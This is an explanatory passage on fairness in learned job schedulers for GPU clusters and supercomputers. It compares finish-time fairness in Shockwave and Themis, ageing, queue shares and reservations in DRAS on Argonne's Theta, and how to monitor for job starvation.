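A single limit for all jobs is awkward when some take minutes and others take days. Finish-time fairness, which the GPU scheduler Themis used in 2020, gives each job a deadline that depends on its length. Zheng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Shockwave*, define it as

ρ = actual completion time ÷ (time the job would take alone × number of jobs competing)

If a job would take two hours alone and three jobs are competing, its deadline is six hours. Finishing in five hours gives a ρ of 0.83, and finishing in nine gives 1.5. A job counts as unfairly treated if its ρ is above 1.

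Zheng and colleagues' scheduler, Shockwave, runs a simulated market. Each job gets a budget to spend on GPU time over the next hour, and the scheduler looks for prices at which all the GPU time sells. These prices are Lagrange multipliers for the limit on the number of GPUs, so a price is above zero only when every GPU is taken. The allocation maximises the sum of the logarithms of the jobs' progress, weighted by their budgets, which is α-fairness with α at 1. Jobs that look likely to miss their deadlines get larger budgets. Another weighted term discourages a long makespan. Because Zheng and colleagues scaled this term by the predicted running time of all the jobs, results were similar for weights from 0.1 to 10.

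They compared Shockwave with other schedulers in simulations of 64 to 256 GPUs with about 220 to 900 jobs.

| Scheduler | Makespan, relative to Shockwave | Mean completion time, relative to Shockwave | Highest ρ, relative to Shockwave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themis | 1.26 to 1.35 times | Similar | 2.5 times |
| Gavel | 1.30 to 1.34 times | Similar | 2.4 times |
| AlloX | 1.35 to 1.37 times | Similar | 3.1 times |
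| Gandiva-Fair | 1.21 to 1.30 times | 16 to 22% longer | 3.9 times |

Shockwave treated about 4 per cent of jobs unfairly, and the other fair schedulers about six times that share. On a real cluster of 32 GPUs with 120 jobs, a scheduler designed only to minimise makespan treated 70.8 per cent of jobs unfairly, with a highest ρ of 5.79. Shockwave had a similar makespan and a highest ρ of 1.82. In that test AlloX had a lower mean completion time than Shockwave because it favoured short jobs and delayed long ones.

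These results are good but fall short of the theory. Zheng and colleagues prove that no job in an ideal market with equal budgets has a ρ above 1. The real scheduler has to predict how long jobs will take and plans only a limited time ahead. When the researchers added random errors of up to 100 per cent to its predictions, fairness got worse only slowly, but efficiency fell by more than 30 per cent.

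The Shockwave paper compares its scheduler with Pollux, whose mean completion time was a third of Shockwave's. Much of that difference arose because Pollux could change how many GPUs a job used, while the Shockwave prototype could not. Pollux was less fair, although its objective penalises unequal progress in each round of allocation. Small inequalities can add up over a job's lifetime if they repeatedly disadvantage the same job.

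The measure also has weaknesses. One training job sped up as it ran, by up to 1.7 times. Themis had calculated the deadline from the slower early speed, so it set the deadline too late and gave the job low priority at the start. By the time the estimate improved, the job could no longer catch up, and it took more than twice as long as its proper deadline allowed. Deadlines also get later as the queue grows. A job that needs 100 hours alone can take 1,000 hours among ten competitors and still count as fairly treated.

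### Restricting the scheduler's decisions

All the methods so far discourage the scheduler from starving a job but still allow it. Designers can also forbid it outright. *RLScheduler*, for instance, treats any decision that would break a user's quota as illegal, just as it does when a job needs more computers than are free. A similar rule, that every expert in a language model must have at least one copy, stopped an exploit in AI-written code.

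Ageing, which raises a job's priority as it waits, is the oldest method of this kind. Suppose a waiting job in Slurm's formula gains ten points an hour and all the other terms together can add at most 1,000. Then no job that arrives more than 100 hours later can outrank it, however a learning system adjusts the other weights within that limit.

The guarantee disappears if the bonus for age has a ceiling. The scheduler in *OAK* ranks possible allocations by

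score = √(goodput × restart factor) × age boost

where goodput measures useful training progress and the restart factor is lower for jobs that lose a lot of time to restarts. The age boost is bounded. If it could at most double a score, a new job with more than four times the goodput would still rank above the old one after any wait.

Designers can instead reserve part of the cluster for each class of job. The scheduler in *A Case for Task Sampling based Learning for Cluster Job Scheduling* (Jajoo, Hu and colleagues, 2021) runs a few of a job's tasks to estimate its total work, then places the job in one of ten queues. Jobs with less work go into higher-priority queues, but every queue gets a share of the cluster so that short jobs cannot keep long ones waiting indefinitely.

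The protection this gives depends on each queue's share of the cluster. In the experiments, each queue had a tenth of the weight of the one above. A job with 100 hours of work goes into the fourth queue, which gets about 0.09 per cent of the cluster when the queues above it are busy. The job would never starve in the strict sense, but at that share it would take at least 31 days on 150 machines that each run one task at a time.

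A fairness guarantee may also cover only some requests. *Efficiency and Cost Alignment in Batched LLM Serving via Resource-Fair Scheduling* (2026) describes a rule for language-model servers that limits how far one answer in a batch can get ahead of another. After forming a batch, the server admits a new request only while the answer that is furthest along is still within the limit. All the answers then move forward together, so the gap never exceeds the limit. But the rule doesn't protect requests still in the queue. It may make them wait longer, because once a long answer passes the limit, the server admits no new requests until that answer finishes.

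#### Reservations on Theta

Ageing does not solve the problem of the university's 64-computer simulation either. *FAIR-Compute* describes Slurm's basic ranking as considering only jobs that fit on the free computers. Without a reservation, the large job can therefore have the highest priority and still never run.

DRAS has reservations built into its design. Its neural network first chooses a job from a window at the front of the queue, where the oldest jobs are. The job starts if enough computers are free; otherwise, DRAS reserves computers for it at the earliest time enough will be available. The network then picks other jobs to run in the meantime, choosing only jobs that will finish before the reserved time. Since the machine stops any job that exceeds its requested time, these jobs cannot delay the reserved one.

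Fan and colleagues used three months of jobs from Theta, a supercomputer at Argonne with 4,360 computers for ordinary jobs, to train and validate two versions of DRAS with different learning methods. They then replayed the next 21 months of jobs in a simulator.

| Scheduler | Reserves computers | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served, with gaps filled | Yes | 13 days |
| DRAS, policy gradient | Yes | 16 days |
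| DRAS, Q-learning | Yes | 20 days |
| Largest job that fits | No | 95 days |
| Simplified Decima | No | 170 days |
| Random choice | No | 170 days |

No job on Theta could run for more than a day, so if the scheduler had reserved computers for the job that waited 170 days, they would all have come free within a day. Even the rule that always picked the largest job that fitted left jobs waiting for 95 days, because the largest jobs hardly ever fitted.

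The simplified Decima was a poor substitute for the original. Fan and colleagues removed the network that reads a job's stages, because supercomputer jobs don't have stages, and gave the simplified version DRAS's description of the queue. It served as a baseline for the two-level design, so it presumably learned from the same reward, including the term for waiting time. Its longest wait was no shorter than under random choice.

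A conventional optimiser provides better evidence that rewarding the goal was not enough, because it definitely had the same objective as DRAS. It made no reservations, and its longest wait was twice as long as DRAS's. Planning could explain part of the gap, since the optimiser considered only the immediate gain from each decision while DRAS learned to maximise the total over time. But increasing the reward for choosing large, old jobs helps little when the scheduler cannot choose them until the machine happens to be nearly empty.

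The reservations seem to have done little harm in this case. Compared with first come, first served, DRAS greatly reduced the waits of jobs that started at once or filled gaps, and reserved jobs waited only slightly longer. In the policy-gradient version, reserved jobs were under 8 per cent of all jobs but used 55 per cent of the computing time.

DRAS still has no proven maximum wait, because the network chooses which job in the window gets the reservation and nothing in the design forces it to choose a particular one. A stricter version could reserve computers for the oldest job whenever that job's wait passed a set limit, but this would remove some of the freedom that makes DRAS faster than first come, first served.

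### Watching what the scheduler does not optimise

The simplified Decima did well on utilisation in the same tests, so a computing centre that tracked only utilisation would have seen no problem while large jobs waited for months. The starvation became obvious when Fan and colleagues plotted each job's wait against its size. Any operator can make this plot, whatever the scheduler's objective, and it should include jobs that have not started yet.

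Average completion time can improve even when the typical job gets slower. On one of their three logs, Jajoo and colleagues cut the average by a factor of 1.28 compared with an earlier predictor, but the median change was an increase of about 9 per cent in a job's completion time.

Monitoring helps only if somebody acts on it, and it is easier to agree on the action beforehand. A centre like Theta could decide to switch to first come, first served whenever a job has waited more than two weeks, and to switch back once that job has started. The 13-day maximum in the table suggests that, with a similar workload, a job would rarely wait that long unless the learned scheduler's choices caused it.

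A measure that staff only monitor can also become a target, even if it is never part of the reward. Suppose they retrain the scheduler whenever the longest wait in a test looks bad, and keep the first version that passes. If a bad version has a 5 per cent chance of passing because the test month happened to be easy, there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one of 20 independent bad versions will pass. The staff would then have selected for a lucky test result. To find out whether the chosen version handles large jobs well, they need to test it on months of jobs that they did not use to choose it.
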